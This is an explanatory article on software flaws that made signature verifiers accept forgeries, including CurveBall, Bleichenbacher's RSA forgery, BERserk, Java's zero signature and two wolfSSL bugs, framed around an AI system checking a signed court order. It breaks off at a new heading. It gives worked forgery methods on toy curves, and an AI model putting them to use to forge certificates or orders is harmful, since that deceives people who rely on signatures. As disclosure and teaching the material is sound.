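# Flaws in signature verification software and what they mean for AI systems that obey signed orders

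## What does software do when it checks a digital signature?

A digital signature is a short string of data attached to a message. Anyone with the signer's public key can use the signature to check that the holder of the matching private key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since. A program called a verifier does the checking. It takes a message, a signature and a public key and returns "valid" or "invalid". Software updates, secure websites and electronic payments all depend on verifiers. Errors in the program, called verification flaws, have caused some verifiers to return "valid" for signatures that the key holder never made, even though nobody had stolen a key or broken a cipher.

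Suppose an AI system working for an internet provider receives a PDF presented as a court order. The order tells the provider to hand over a customer's messages, and it carries a digital signature in the court's name. The AI system has instructions to comply with genuine orders and refuse fakes. It passes the file to a validation library, which checks the signature and returns "valid". The AI system is a downstream application, meaning software that relies on a library's answer, and that answer is its only evidence that the order is genuine. To produce it, the library had to parse the file, find the signature, decide which bytes it covers, put those bytes into standard form and hash them, choose an algorithm and a key, do the arithmetic, check the court's certificate and decide the result. An error at any of these steps can change the answer.

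### From the file to the hash

Parsing turns a sequence of bytes into a structure of pages, fields and attachments. The library then looks for a signature in that structure. Neither step uses cryptography, but together they determine what the cryptography will act on.

The library next has to work out which bytes the signature covers. It rarely covers the whole file, partly because a signature cannot cover itself. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, publishes procedures for creating and validating signatures, and its 2021 draft lets a signer sign only certain parts of a document. The draft also distinguishes signed attributes, which the signature protects, from unsigned attributes, which it does not protect and which can be added later. The library therefore relies on the file to determine what the court signed, and the downstream application must then read only that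 content. If it doesn't, a forger can use signature wrapping, which moves the signed content elsewhere in the file so that the library checks that content while the application reads a forgery.

Two files can differ in spacing or field order and still be the same document for practical purposes. Canonicalization rewrites a document into one standard form before hashing, so that equivalent documents give the same hash. ETSI lists it as optional pre-processing, along with filters and transformations that select or rearrange content.

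A hash function then condenses the result, whatever its length, into a short string of fixed size, often 256 bits. Changing a single letter of the order gives an unrelated hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. This second property is important because the signing arithmetic operates only on the hash. If a forger could write another order with the same hash, the court's genuine signature would be valid for both.

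### The arithmetic

The library now needs an algorithm and a public key. In most formats, the file specifies the algorithm and includes a certificate that contains the key. This means an untrusted file supplies the instructions for checking it, so a careful verifier compares those instructions with its own list of what it will accept.

A signer has two keys, a private key that they keep secret and use to sign, and a public key that everyone else uses to check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, approves three algorithms. This section describes one of them in detail, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA).

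An elliptic curve here is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p, plus an extra "point at infinity", which acts as zero. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third. For a point G, kG means the sum of k copies of G. The standard fixes a generator G of order n, which means that nG is the point at infinity and no smaller positive multiple is. Computing kG from k is easy, but no publicly known method can feasibly recover k from kG on a large, well-chosen curve. The scheme relies on that difficulty. The private key is a secret number d between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point Q = dG.

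To sign a message whose hash, read as a whole number, is e, the signer does the following:

1. Choose a fresh secret number k between 1 and n − 1.
2. Compute the point R = kG and let r be its x-coordinate modulo n.
3. Compute s = (e + rd)/k mod n. (Division modulo n means multiplying by the inverse.)
4. Output the pair (r, s), or start again if either number is zero.

The verifier has e, r, s, G and Q, but neither d nor k:

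1. Reject unless r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1.
2. Compute u = e/s mod n and v = r/s mod n.
3. Compute the point uG + vQ, and reject if it is the point at infinity.
4. Accept if the x-coordinate of that point, modulo n, equals r. Otherwise reject.

The verifier checks whether the x-coordinate of (e/s)G + (r/s)Q equals r. A genuine signature passes because Q = dG, which makes the sum ((e + rd)/s)G. By the definition of s, (e + rd)/s equals k, so the sum is kG, and the verifier recovers R without learning k.

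The check can be done by hand on the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1), which has order 19. Suppose the private key is 7, so Q = 7G = (0, 6), the court order hashes to e = 16, and the court picks k = 5. Then R = 5G = (9, 16), so r = 9, and s = (16 + 9·7)/5 = 12 modulo 19. The signature is (9, 12). The verifier computes u = 16/12 = 14 and v = 9/12 = 15 modulo 19, then adds 14G = (9, 1) and 15Q = (7, 11) to get (9, 16). It accepts the signature because the x-coordinate, 9, equals r. If a forger keeps the signature but changes the order so that the hash becomes 3, then u = 5 and the sum is (3, 16), and the verifier rejects because 3 is not 9. On a curve this small, anybody can find the private key by trying all 18 candidates, but real curves have an n of around 256 bits or more.

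The equations are reliable only if G, n and the curve are the right ones and Q is a valid point on the curve. NIST requires assurance of the curve and its generator before verification begins, and the 2020 Windows flaw was in this step.

### From the key to the court

The arithmetic shows that the holder of the private key matching Q signed this hash, but not who that holder is. A forger can make a key pair in a second and label it with the court's name.

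Certificates close this gap. A certificate is a signed statement, usually in the X.509 format, that a public key belongs to a named person, office or machine. The organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Checking the authority's signature also requires a key, which may come in another certificate signed by another authority. The chain continues until it reaches a trust anchor, a root certificate that the verifier trusts without further proof. The reason for trusting it lies outside the mathematics. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), which sets the internet's rules for these checks, bases the trust on delivery by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure". Typically, the maker of the operating system shipped the root certificate with the product, or an administrator installed it.

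For the court order, the chain might run from a national root to an authority for government offices, then to the court. Chain validation starts at the trust anchor and works down. For each certificate, the verifier checks the signature with the public key of the authority above, confirms that the issuer's name matches that authority's name, and checks that the certificate is within its validity dates and has not been revoked. It must also check that each issuer was allowed to issue the next certificate. X.509 certificates have a field that shows whether the holder is an authority, and they may limit the names for which an authority can issue certificates.

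Revocation has a built-in delay. When an authority learns that a key has been stolen, it adds the key's certificate to a signed list of revoked certificates. If it issues the list weekly, a verifier may keep accepting the key for up to a week. Online status checks shorten the delay but require trusting the online service.

Cooper and colleagues specify the result that chain validation must produce but let programmers use any algorithm that produces it. Their specification also doesn't cover how to find the right chain to validate. Different libraries therefore contain quite different code for the same job.

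### The verdict

The last step is to report the result. ETSI's procedures allow TOTAL-PASSED, TOTAL-FAILED and INDETERMINATE, the last for cases that the available evidence does not settle. Somebody has to decide what a downstream application sees when the result is INDETERMINATE. In a comment on an earlier draft, recorded in ETSI's *Disposition of Comments* (2015), a reviewer assumes that the calling application can make the verifier skip some checks and so turn INDETERMINATE into TOTAL-PASSED. Such a setting can be reasonable, for instance on a machine with no network connection, but an AI system that receives only "valid" cannot tell whether any checks were skipped.

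A signature can pass every check even if the signer had no authority to issue the order. ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2024), the current edition, covers only whether a signature is "technically valid". The 2021 draft includes an attribute for the signer's role, giving the example of a sales director whose position matters more than their name, but it allows the signer to claim the role without proof.

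A verifier makes a false rejection when it returns "invalid" for something the key holder signed, and a false acceptance when it returns "valid" for something the key holder never signed. False rejections are mostly a nuisance. NIST notes that a failed check supports no conclusion about whether the data is correct. False acceptances are more serious because they let a forger issue orders in the key holder's name.

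### Why proofs and ordinary tests miss false acceptance

A typical theorem about a signature scheme assumes that some mathematical problem is hard and that the hash function has no exploitable structure. It concludes that a forger without the private key has a negligible chance of finding a new message and a signature that the verification algorithm accepts. The algorithm in the theorem is a list of steps like the four above, carried out exactly. If a program meant to carry out those steps omits one, or mishandles a number of unusual size, it computes a different function and the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem usually does not cover parsing, the choice of bytes or the certificate chain. NIST likewise warns in its own standard that "conformance to this standard does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure."

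The obvious test of a verifier, signing many documents and checking that it accepts them, can reveal only false rejections, because the correct answer for a genuine signature is always "valid". A program that returned "valid" for every input would pass this test, even though it would also accept every forgery.

Tests with damaged signatures are better, and would catch the one-line program immediately. But on a 256-bit curve there are roughly 2⁵¹² possible pairs (r, s), and a verifier that wrongly accepts one peculiar pair will still reject billions of randomly altered ones. To find the flaw, the tester has to suspect that pair beforehand or have some way to search for it. Everyday use doesn't help much either. People complain when software refuses a good document, but they may not notice a successful forgery because it can look like any other document.

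### Three ways to a forged order

A forger who wants the library to return "valid" for a fake court order can break the mathematics of the signature scheme, obtain the signing key or exploit a flaw in the verification software.

Breaking the mathematics means computing d from Q or finding another way to produce signatures without d. This is rare but no longer purely theoretical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's AI models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. The statement names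 no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether signature schemes are among those affected.

A forger who obtains the private key doesn't need to break the mathematics. The forger can steal the key or bribe someone for it, but a careless signer can also reveal it. Anyone who learns the secret number k behind a single signature can rearrange the signing equation into d = (sk − e)/r mod n and calculate the private key d. On the toy curve this is (12·5 − 16)/9 modulo 19, which gives the private key, 7. NIST therefore requires the same protection for k as for d. A forger can also gain much the same power without stealing a key, if a certificate authority certifies the forger's own key in the court's name.

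To exploit a flaw in the verifier, a forger needs a file that the library wrongly accepts, not a mathematical discovery or any contact with the court. The court will find nothing unusual in its own records, because its signing key was never used. A court that suspects theft can revoke its certificate and switch to a new key, but if the error is in the library's arithmetic, signatures under the new key are just as easy to forge. Moving to post-quantum algorithms replaces the mathematics but also brings in new verification code, which can have errors of its own. The library's maintainers have to fix the flaw, and the fix protects the internet provider only once the AI system uses the corrected version.

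## How did Windows come to accept forged certificates in 2020?

On 14 January 2020, Microsoft released a patch for an error in the part of Windows that validates certificates. The error, catalogued as CVE-2020-0601 and nicknamed CurveBall by researchers, let a forger make certificates that Windows traced to a genuine trust anchor. The forger needed only a certificate authority's public key, which anyone can read in the authority's root certificate. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the error and reported it to Microsoft.

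### Choosing the generator to fit the key

In ECDSA, the public key Q equals dG, where d is the private key and G is a generator, so Q determines d only for a given G. Most certificates name a standard curve, and the verifier looks up that curve's generator. But an X.509 certificate may instead specify its own prime, coefficients a and b, generator and generator order. Trend Micro's *A Technical Analysis of CurveBall (CVE-2020-0601)* traces the flaw to the way Windows handled root certificates that specify their own parameters.

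To impersonate an authority whose public key is Q, a forger writes a new root certificate that keeps Q, the curve and the order n, but declares a different generator, G' = Q. The certificate's private key is the number d' for which Q = d'G'. Since G' = Q, d' is 1, and the forger doesn't have to look for the authority's private key.

On the toy curve from the previous section, where G = (5, 1) has order 19, let the authority's public key be Q = 7G = (0, 6). The forger makes a certificate that ties the forger's own key to the court's name and hashes to e = 5. The forger signs it with private key 1, generator G' = Q and k = 3. This gives R = 3Q = (6, 3), so r = 6, and s = (5 + 6·1)/3 = 10 modulo 19. The forged signature is (6, 10).

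A verifier computes u = 5/10 = 10 and v = 6/10 = 12 modulo 19. What happens next depends on the generator it uses:

- With the forger's generator, the sum is 10Q + 12Q = 22Q. Since 19Q is the point at infinity, this equals 3Q = (6, 3). The x-coordinate is 6, which equals r, and the verifier accepts.
- With the real generator, the sum is 10G + 12Q = 10G + 84G = 94G, which equals 18G = (5, 16). The x-coordinate is 5, and the verifier rejects.

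The simplest private key to choose is 1, but the generator is then identical to the public key, which is easy to spot, and anybody could sign with the same forged root. *Exploiting the Windows CryptoAPI Vulnerability* (2020), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the general method. The forger picks any private key x and sets the generator to G' = Q/x, which means multiplying Q by the inverse of x modulo n, so that xG' = Q. On the toy curve, x = 2 gives G' = 10Q = (16, 4). Trail of Bits credits the idea to a 2004 paper by Vaudenay, so the attack was published about sixteen years before Microsoft patched Windows.

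### What Windows compared

Windows did the signature arithmetic correctly. The forged signature satisfies the verification equation if the verifier takes its generator from the forged root. Windows should have stopped the forger at the next step, when it decided whether that root was a trust anchor.

Take a browser connecting to a fake website, which sends a certificate for the site together with the forged root. According to Trend Micro, the Windows library crypt32.dll then did the following:

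1. It checked the forged root's signature on itself and the root's signature on the site's certificate, using the key and parameters in the forged root. Both passed.
2. It searched the store of trusted certificates for one with the same public key, comparing short hashes of the keys. It found the genuine root.
3. Because the hashes matched, it treated the forged root as trusted and compared nothing further. The hash covered Q but not the generator.

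Trail of Bits adds that Windows checked the parameters of most certificates and skipped the check only when the key matched a root certificate it had already cached. A forger therefore had to imitate a root cached on the victim's machine, but this hardly restricted forgeries of the common authorities.

Two McAfee engineers, Schnellbächer and Stecher, observed the same behaviour in tests. In *What CVE-2020-0601 Teaches Us About Microsoft's TLS Certificate Verification Process*, they describe redirecting a test machine's request for Google to their own server, which presented a forged root named "EVIL CA". The browser reported that a genuine authority, Sectigo, had signed the site's certificate, but the certificate viewer, one click away, listed EVIL CA as the issuer. Their first attempt had failed because they sent only the site's certificate, presumably leaving Windows to check it against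 the genuine root and its generator. Kudelski Security (2020) thought in an early analysis that the forged root also needed the genuine root's serial number, but in the McAfee tests neither the name nor the serial number made any difference.

Matching root certificates by public key was once safe. In RSA, an older signature algorithm that many certificates still use, the public key contains every number the check needs, so two certificates with the same public key also have the same private key. Schnellbächer and Stecher guess that Microsoft kept the method for convenience, because it lets a company that changes its name issue a new root certificate for its old key pair without updating every machine. But with explicit curve parameters, two certificates can have the same public key and different private keys. Windows 8.1 and earlier did not support keys with such parameters and so never trusted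 the forgeries, according to a CERT Coordination Center notice, *Microsoft Windows CryptoAPI fails to properly validate ECC certificate chains* (Dormann, 2020). The flaw affected only Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 and 2019.

It is debatable how much the standard was to blame. Ziring, then technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, wrote in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* that the standards were sound and "it is one implementation that needs repair." Trail of Bits agreed that the missing comparison was Microsoft's mistake, but added that experts had known for years that explicitly specified curves were a bad idea. The immunity of Windows 8.1 supports Trail of Bits's view, because a verifier that accepts only named curves doesn't need to compare generators.

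Microsoft's fix was small. Trend Micro compared the library before and after the patch and found a new function that checks whether both the key and its parameters match those of the trusted root. If they don't, Windows checks the site's certificate again using the genuine root. On the toy curve, that second check would use the real G, arrive at (5, 16) and reject the forgery. The patched library also writes an entry to the Windows event log when it detects a suspected forgery.

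Schnellbächer and Stecher recommended a more thorough change, in which the software finds the trusted root first and uses only that root's key and parameters for the arithmetic. Then, if a programmer forgot to compare some field, the software would at worst reject a valid certificate. According to Trend Micro, the patched code still does the arithmetic with the untrusted root first and relies on the comparison afterwards to catch any difference.

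### One component behind many applications

The NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), an advisory issued on the day of the patch, lists three uses that the flaw put at risk: secure web connections, signed files and emails, and signed programs. Different applications handle these uses, but many of them rely on the same Windows component to check whether a certificate can be trusted. Dormann warned that any software, Microsoft's or not, could wrongly trust a certificate if it relied on the Windows function CertGetCertificateChain(). SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for January 2020* (2020) gives Google Chrome as an example.

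The programmers of these applications had made no mistake. They had left the difficult job of checking certificates to Windows, which is usually wiser than writing new code for it, so they could not have found the error by reviewing their own work. Some applications escaped because they checked certificates differently. KeyChest's *Massive MS Windows bug* reports that a demonstration by the researcher Saleem Rashid worked in every browser except Firefox, which has its own cryptographic library. According to Kudelski Security, Windows Update was also safe because it requires one particular RSA certificate chain.

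Using RSA did not protect other software publishers. As SANS pointed out, the code that checks a program's signature has no record of which algorithm the publisher normally uses, so a forger could put an elliptic-curve signature on malware and attribute it to a company that had always signed with RSA.

The harm also depended on how much people relied on signatures. SANS told organisations that let their staff run any downloaded program not to worry much, since they were not checking signatures anyway. Careful organisations that blocked unsigned software had the most to lose. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Windows Operating Systems* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that malware with a forged signature could get past protections that allow only validly signed programs to run. The internet provider's AI system also relied on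 signatures, so on an unpatched Windows 10 machine, with a validation library that left the certificate check to Windows, it could have received a "valid" result for a forged court order.

### From the patch to working attacks

On 13 January, shortly before the patch came out, the news site Krebs on Security (2020) reported the flaw and said that Microsoft had already given a fix to branches of the US military and other important customers under secrecy agreements. Gruhn (2020) replied for Microsoft in *January 2020 Security Updates* that no organisation receives updates for production use ahead of the normal schedule, although selected ones get early versions that they may use only for testing. The two accounts may well describe the same deliveries.

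Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and the NSA called it severe. CISA treated it as an emergency and, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020), ordered most civilian federal departments to patch every affected machine within ten business days.

Neither Microsoft nor the NSA had explained the mechanism, but the NSA had told administrators to look for attacks by checking for certificates whose explicit parameters only partly matched a standard curve, especially if the certificate also contained a trusted certificate's public key. This was nearly enough for a cryptographer to work out the flaw. Kudelski Security credited the hint when it published a working demonstration, about 50 lines of Python, on 15 January. By then Rashid had shown a fake signature on a copy of the program 7-Zip and an interception of a connection to GitHub. Schneier on Security's *Critical Windows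 Vulnerability Discovered by NSA* reports that the first demonstration came less than 24 hours after the announcement.

Kudelski Security defended publishing its code by arguing that ordinary criminals would find the flaw hard to use, because intercepting web traffic requires control of the victim's network. That argument holds for web connections but is less convincing for signed programs, because the forged signature comes with the file and the attacker only needs to get somebody to open it.

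The evidence that anyone used the flaw is thin. On the day of the patch, both Microsoft and the NSA said they had seen no attacks. Nine months later, the NSA's *Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Publicly Known Vulnerabilities* (2020) included it among 25 flaws that Chinese state hackers had "recently leveraged, or scanned-for". The advisory does not specify which applied to CurveBall, and it describes no incident. GCVE's *CVE-2020-0601* (2020), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that CISA added the flaw to the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, with its use in ransomware marked "Unknown". The catalogue entry identifies no victim. The two official listings make it likely that somebody used CurveBall, but nothing public shows against whom or with what result.

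### The NSA's decision to disclose

The NSA could have kept the flaw for its own operations, as it had done with an earlier Windows flaw. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In shift, NSA tells Microsoft of flaw* (2020) reports that the agency used EternalBlue, a hacking tool built on that earlier flaw, for more than five years and alerted Microsoft only after learning that others had obtained the tool. Criminals later used the leaked tool in the WannaCry ransomware attacks.

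CurveBall went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies weigh the defensive value of disclosing a flaw against the value of exploiting it. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, explained the decision in MIT Technology Review's *The NSA found a dangerous flaw in Windows* as a way to build trust. The NSA had reported flaws to companies before but had never publicly taken credit for one. Schneier noted that Neuberger did not answer when a caller at the press briefing asked how long the agency had known about the flaw. The public therefore cannot tell whether the NSA reported it within weeks or after years of use.

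Experts also disagreed about how much the NSA lost by disclosing the flaw. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch thought NSA hackers would have loved to use it for years. Kudelski Security guessed the agency preferred to get American systems patched, because the flaw exposed so many of them and was awkward to use in attacks. If that guess is right, CurveBall was one of the easier flaws to disclose, and the decision is weak evidence of what the agency would do with a forgery method that was more useful to it and less dangerous to American systems.

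The case shows that an intelligence agency found a false acceptance in one of the world's most widely used verifiers before its maker did. This happened again in 2022, when Microsoft patched CVE-2022-34689, another flaw in the same Windows component, after a report from the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Akamai's *Exploiting a Critical Spoofing Vulnerability in Windows CryptoAPI* traces the flaw to a cache that identified certificates by their MD5 hash, although researchers had long known how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. As in 2020, Windows recognised a certificate by something a forger could reproduce. Microsoft released the patch in August but did not announce the flaw until October.

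Other governments' agencies can look for such flaws too, and the American policy does not bind them. Even for the United States, the public record is incomplete. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, counts 39 flaws of all kinds that the government disclosed through the process in fiscal year 2023. Ten were cases reconsidered from earlier years, which suggests that agencies had held them back at first. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that agencies can exclude some flaws from review, and that the number excluded goes to Congress in a classified report.

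## How can a signature that proves nothing pass the arithmetic check?

In the CurveBall case, Windows did the signature arithmetic correctly and then trusted the wrong root certificate. Other verifiers have made mistakes in the arithmetic step and returned "valid" for signatures that anybody could have made. These signatures pass the final comparison only because the verifier skipped a condition needed for a match to prove anything, such as a number being nonzero or a hash being in its proper place.

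### Free space after the hash

The best-known early example concerns RSA. An RSA public key consists of a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent, which was often 3 for speed. With an exponent of 3, the signer turns the hash of the message into a number M and uses the secret primes to find a number s whose cube leaves the remainder M when divided by N. The verifier only has to cube s, divide by N and look at the remainder. The signature is thus a cube root of M modulo N, and for a large N there is no publicly known way to compute such roots in general without the primes.

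Some cube roots are easy to find, though. If N = 55, the signature on M = 7 is 28, because 28³ = 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. The ordinary cube root of 7, about 1.9, doesn't help find that signature. But the signature on M = 27 is 3, its ordinary cube root. Because 27 is a perfect cube smaller than N, dividing by N leaves 27 as the remainder, so anyone with a calculator can sign it.

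Padding is supposed to stop forgers from exploiting perfect cubes. The PKCS#1 version 1.5 standard turns the hash into a block as long as N. The block starts with the bytes 00 and 01, followed by a long run of FF bytes, another 00, a short code that names the hash function and, at the very end, the hash. Because the format fixes every byte, the block is almost never a perfect cube.

In August 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed, in a short talk at the Crypto conference, that some verifiers did not enforce the whole format. Finney (2006) wrote up the talk, from hurried notes, in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error*. The flawed verifiers cubed the signature, skipped the FF bytes, and read the code and the hash, but never checked that the hash was the last thing in the block. A forger could therefore shorten the run of FF bytes, move the hash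 to the left and put anything in the space to its right.

Free space makes it easy to find a cube that starts with the required digits. No whole number has the cube 123, but 1072³ = 1,231,925,248, which begins with 123. You can find 1072 by writing 123 followed by seven zeros, taking the cube root (1071.4) and rounding up. Valsorda describes the forgery this way and notes that N is irrelevant because the cube is too small for the division to matter.

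Bleichenbacher's own version needs only pencil and paper. For a 3072-bit key, he placed the hash 2072 bits from the right-hand end. Let D be the number formed by the 00 byte, the code and the hash, which together take up 288 bits with the hash function SHA-1, and let t = 2²⁸⁸ − D. The block is then 2³⁰⁵⁷ − t·2²⁰⁷² plus whatever fills the free space. The forged signature is

2¹⁰¹⁹ − t·2³⁴/3,

and its cube is

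2³⁰⁵⁷ − t·2²⁰⁷² + t²·2¹⁰⁸⁷/3 − t³·2¹⁰²/27.

The first two terms match what the verifier checks for. The other two add up to less than 2²⁰⁷², so they fall in the free space, which the flawed verifier doesn't check. The forger needs t to be a multiple of 3 and can arrange that by changing the message slightly.

Few if any certificate authorities used keys that long. Kühn, Pyshkin and colleagues, in *Variants of Bleichenbacher's Low-Exponent Attack on PKCS#1 RSA Signatures*, adapted the forgery to 1024-bit keys, which real authorities did use. A shorter block has less free space, so most hashes don't work. Their program kept adding one second to the forged certificate's expiry date, which changed the hash, until one worked. With SHA-1 this takes about 2¹⁷ attempts, which took two to three minutes on their laptop. Firefox, Opera and Konqueror all trusted authorities whose keys had an exponent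 of 3, so a forger could issue certificates in those authorities' names that unpatched versions would accept.

Bleichenbacher advised people to stop using the exponent 3, because a signer cannot know how carefully other people's software checks signatures. Stiglic (2006), in *Why the exponent 3 error happened*, objected that the libraries were at fault, not the exponent. Finding the cube root of one fixed number modulo N is still hard, but the libraries tolerated garbage, which let forgers solve an easy problem instead. Stiglic is right about the mathematics, but Bleichenbacher's advice also protects people whose software nobody has fixed. The usual exponent is now 65537, and raising even 2, the smallest useful candidate, to that power produces a number more than 65,000 bits long, so the forger can't avoid the division by N.

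### The same forgery in Firefox and Chrome

In September 2014 Mozilla and Google released updates to fix a similar flaw in NSS, the library that handled secure connections in Firefox and, on most platforms, Chrome. Kühn and colleagues had already shown that an older version of NSS accepted blocks with no FF bytes and arbitrary data in front of the hash.

This time the free space was inside the code that names the hash function. That code is written in ASN.1, a general notation for structured data, in which every field starts with its length and the length itself may take up many bytes. ImperialViolet's *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014), a blog post by the cryptographer Adam Langley, explains that NSS read the length into a variable that held only four or eight bytes. Once the variable was full, each new byte pushed out the oldest one, so NSS used only the last few bytes of the length and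 a forger could put anything in the earlier ones.

The free space was now in the middle of the block, with fixed bytes on both sides. Kühn and colleagues had already published a method for this arrangement. The last digits of a cube depend only on the last digits of its root (any number ending in 7 has a cube ending in 3), while its first digits depend almost entirely on the first digits of the root. The forger can therefore choose the end of the signature to produce the right hash and the beginning to produce the right padding. The middle digits of the cube, which the forger doesn't control, fall in the free space.

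According to SecurityWeek, Intel Security, whose researchers were among those who reported the flaw, named it BERserk after the Basic Encoding Rules (BER), which allow such long lengths. CERT/CC's *Mozilla Network Security Services (NSS) fails to properly verify RSA signatures* (2014) warned that an attacker could forge website certificates if the key had a low exponent such as 3. On a security mailing list, Böck (2014) wrote that the flaw had at first seemed unimportant because everyone uses 65537 these days, but that lots of certificate authorities turned out to use 3. Many of them had still not followed the advice Bleichenbacher gave eight years earlier.

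Langley's remedy was for the verifier to build the one correct block itself instead of parsing the block it recovers from the signature. It can do this because it already knows the hash of the message, the hash function and the length of the key. It then compares its block, byte for byte, with the cubed signature, which leaves no room for garbage. NSS switched to this method, but it had to compare against two versions of the block because the standard had long been unclear about whether an unused field should be present but empty or absent.

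Other libraries continued to parse signatures. *A Decade After Bleichenbacher '06, RSA Signature Forgery* describes one of them, a small library called axTLS that skipped most of the data in front of the hash. The paper offers a plausible reason. A certificate also names its hash function in a separate field, so a programmer might think that checking the copy inside the signature was redundant.

### Signatures made of zeros

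The ECDSA check begins by rejecting any signature in which r or s lies outside the range from 1 to n − 1. Java left this step out from version 15 until an update in April 2022. A forger could exploit this flaw, CVE-2022-21449, by setting both numbers to zero.

The verifier has to divide by s, which ought to fail when s is zero, because zero has no inverse. But a common way to compute an inverse modulo a prime n is to raise the number to the power n − 2. On the toy curve, where n = 19, the inverse of 2 is 2¹⁷ = 131,072, which is 10 modulo 19, and 2 · 10 is 1 modulo 19. For s = 0, the same formula gives 0¹⁷ = 0 and no error message. The verifier then gets u = 0 and v = 0, whatever the hash, so the sum is 0G + 0Q, the point at infinity. This point has no x-coordinate, but software may represent the missing value as 0. Böck (2022) explains in *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* that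 Java ended up comparing zero with zero. The message and the public key had no effect on the outcome, so the pair (0, 0) passed as anybody's signature on any message. The third step of the algorithm, which rejects the point at infinity, would also have stopped the forgery, so Java cannot have performed that step properly either.

Java 15 replaced an older verifier written in C++ with one written in Java. Sophos' *Critical cryptographic Java security blunder patched* quotes Neil Madden, who found the flaw, as saying that the C++ code was not vulnerable and that experienced cryptographic engineers seemed to have had no part in the rewrite. Madden also accepted that the rewrite probably improved memory safety. Böck also reports Madden's remark that Wycheproof, Google's public test suite, would have caught the error.

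Four years later the same check turned out to be missing from part of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The part in question verifies ECCSI signatures. In this scheme the verifier works out the signer's public key from the signer's identity and an authority's public key, without needing a certificate for the signer. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC* gives the calculation, which in simplified notation is

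J = s(hG + rY),

where h is a hash that covers the message and Y is the signer's public key. The verifier accepts if the x-coordinate of J equals r. If s is zero, everything in the brackets disappears and J is the point at infinity. wolfSSL treated its x-coordinate as 0, so a signature with r = 0 and s = 0 fitted every message and every signer. An ECCSI signature also contains a curve point, but any valid point would do.

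wolfSSL's ordinary ECDSA verifier already had the range check, and the patch for ECCSI imitates it. Somebody on the project had therefore known about the danger and guarded against it in one file but not in another. The practical harm was probably limited. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-5466, affected only programs built with ECCSI support, and Anthropic found it by analysing the code, without producing a working forgery. wolfSSL rated it as high severity and fixed it in version 5.9.1.

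### An empty hash

Another wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was more serious because it affected ordinary certificates. Anthropic's AI model Claude found it in March 2026.

A verifier can determine which algorithm to use on a certificate from two pieces of data. A field in the certificate names the algorithm the authority signed it with, and the authority's own certificate shows the authority's key type. The two should agree. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA*, wolfSSL chose how to hash the contents based on the certificate's field and chose the verification routine based on the authority's key, but never compared the two.

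A forger could write a certificate in the name of an authority that had an ECDSA key but name the algorithm as Ed25519, a newer elliptic-curve scheme. Ed25519 does its own hashing later, so wolfSSL's hash step did nothing and left the hash length at zero. This would have been correct for a real Ed25519 signature, but because the authority had an ECDSA key, wolfSSL ran the ECDSA routine next. That routine checked whether the hash was too long but not whether it was too short, and it read the empty hash as e = 0.

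When e = 0, u is also 0, so the ECDSA check only tests whether the x-coordinate of (r/s)Q equals r. The forger picks any number k, computes the point kQ, takes its x-coordinate as r and sets s = r/k. Then r/s equals k, so the signature passes.

On the toy curve, let the authority's public key be Q = (0, 6) and let the forger choose k = 3. Then 3Q = (6, 3), so r = 6 and s = 6/3 = 2. The verifier computes u = 0/2 = 0 and v = 6/2 = 3, adds 0G and 3Q to get (6, 3), and accepts because the x-coordinate equals r. The forger never needed the private key, 7. If the verifier had hashed the certificate and got e = 3, then u would be 3/2 = 11 modulo 19, and the verifier would reject because 11G + 3Q = (16, 4), whose x-coordinate is not 6. The forger doesn't have to replace the generator G with a point of their own choosing, as in CurveBall, because u = 0 already removes G from the sum.

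The certificate's contents also drop out of the calculation, so the same pair, (6, 2), passes the check for any certificate the forger writes in that authority's name. A forger could certify their own key as the court's and then use it to sign orders in the normal way. Anthropic's example is a fake website whose certificate leads to DigiCert Global Root G3, a genuine trust anchor. The fake website could impersonate any site to a program that relied on wolfSSL.

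NVD's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10, assigned by wolfSSL itself. According to the entry, the flaw affected ECDSA checks only in copies of the library that also had the Ed25519 family or ML-DSA switched on. ML-DSA is one of the new signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, so a manufacturer that turned it on to prepare for them could have exposed its existing ECDSA checks to forgery with an ordinary computer.

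Anthropic reported the flaw on the day Claude found it, and wolfSSL released a patch thirteen days later, on 8 April. Anthropic had suggested that wolfSSL reject any certificate whose named algorithm doesn't match the authority's key and, as a backup, reject empty hashes. Either check would have stopped this forgery.

### A public key equal to zero

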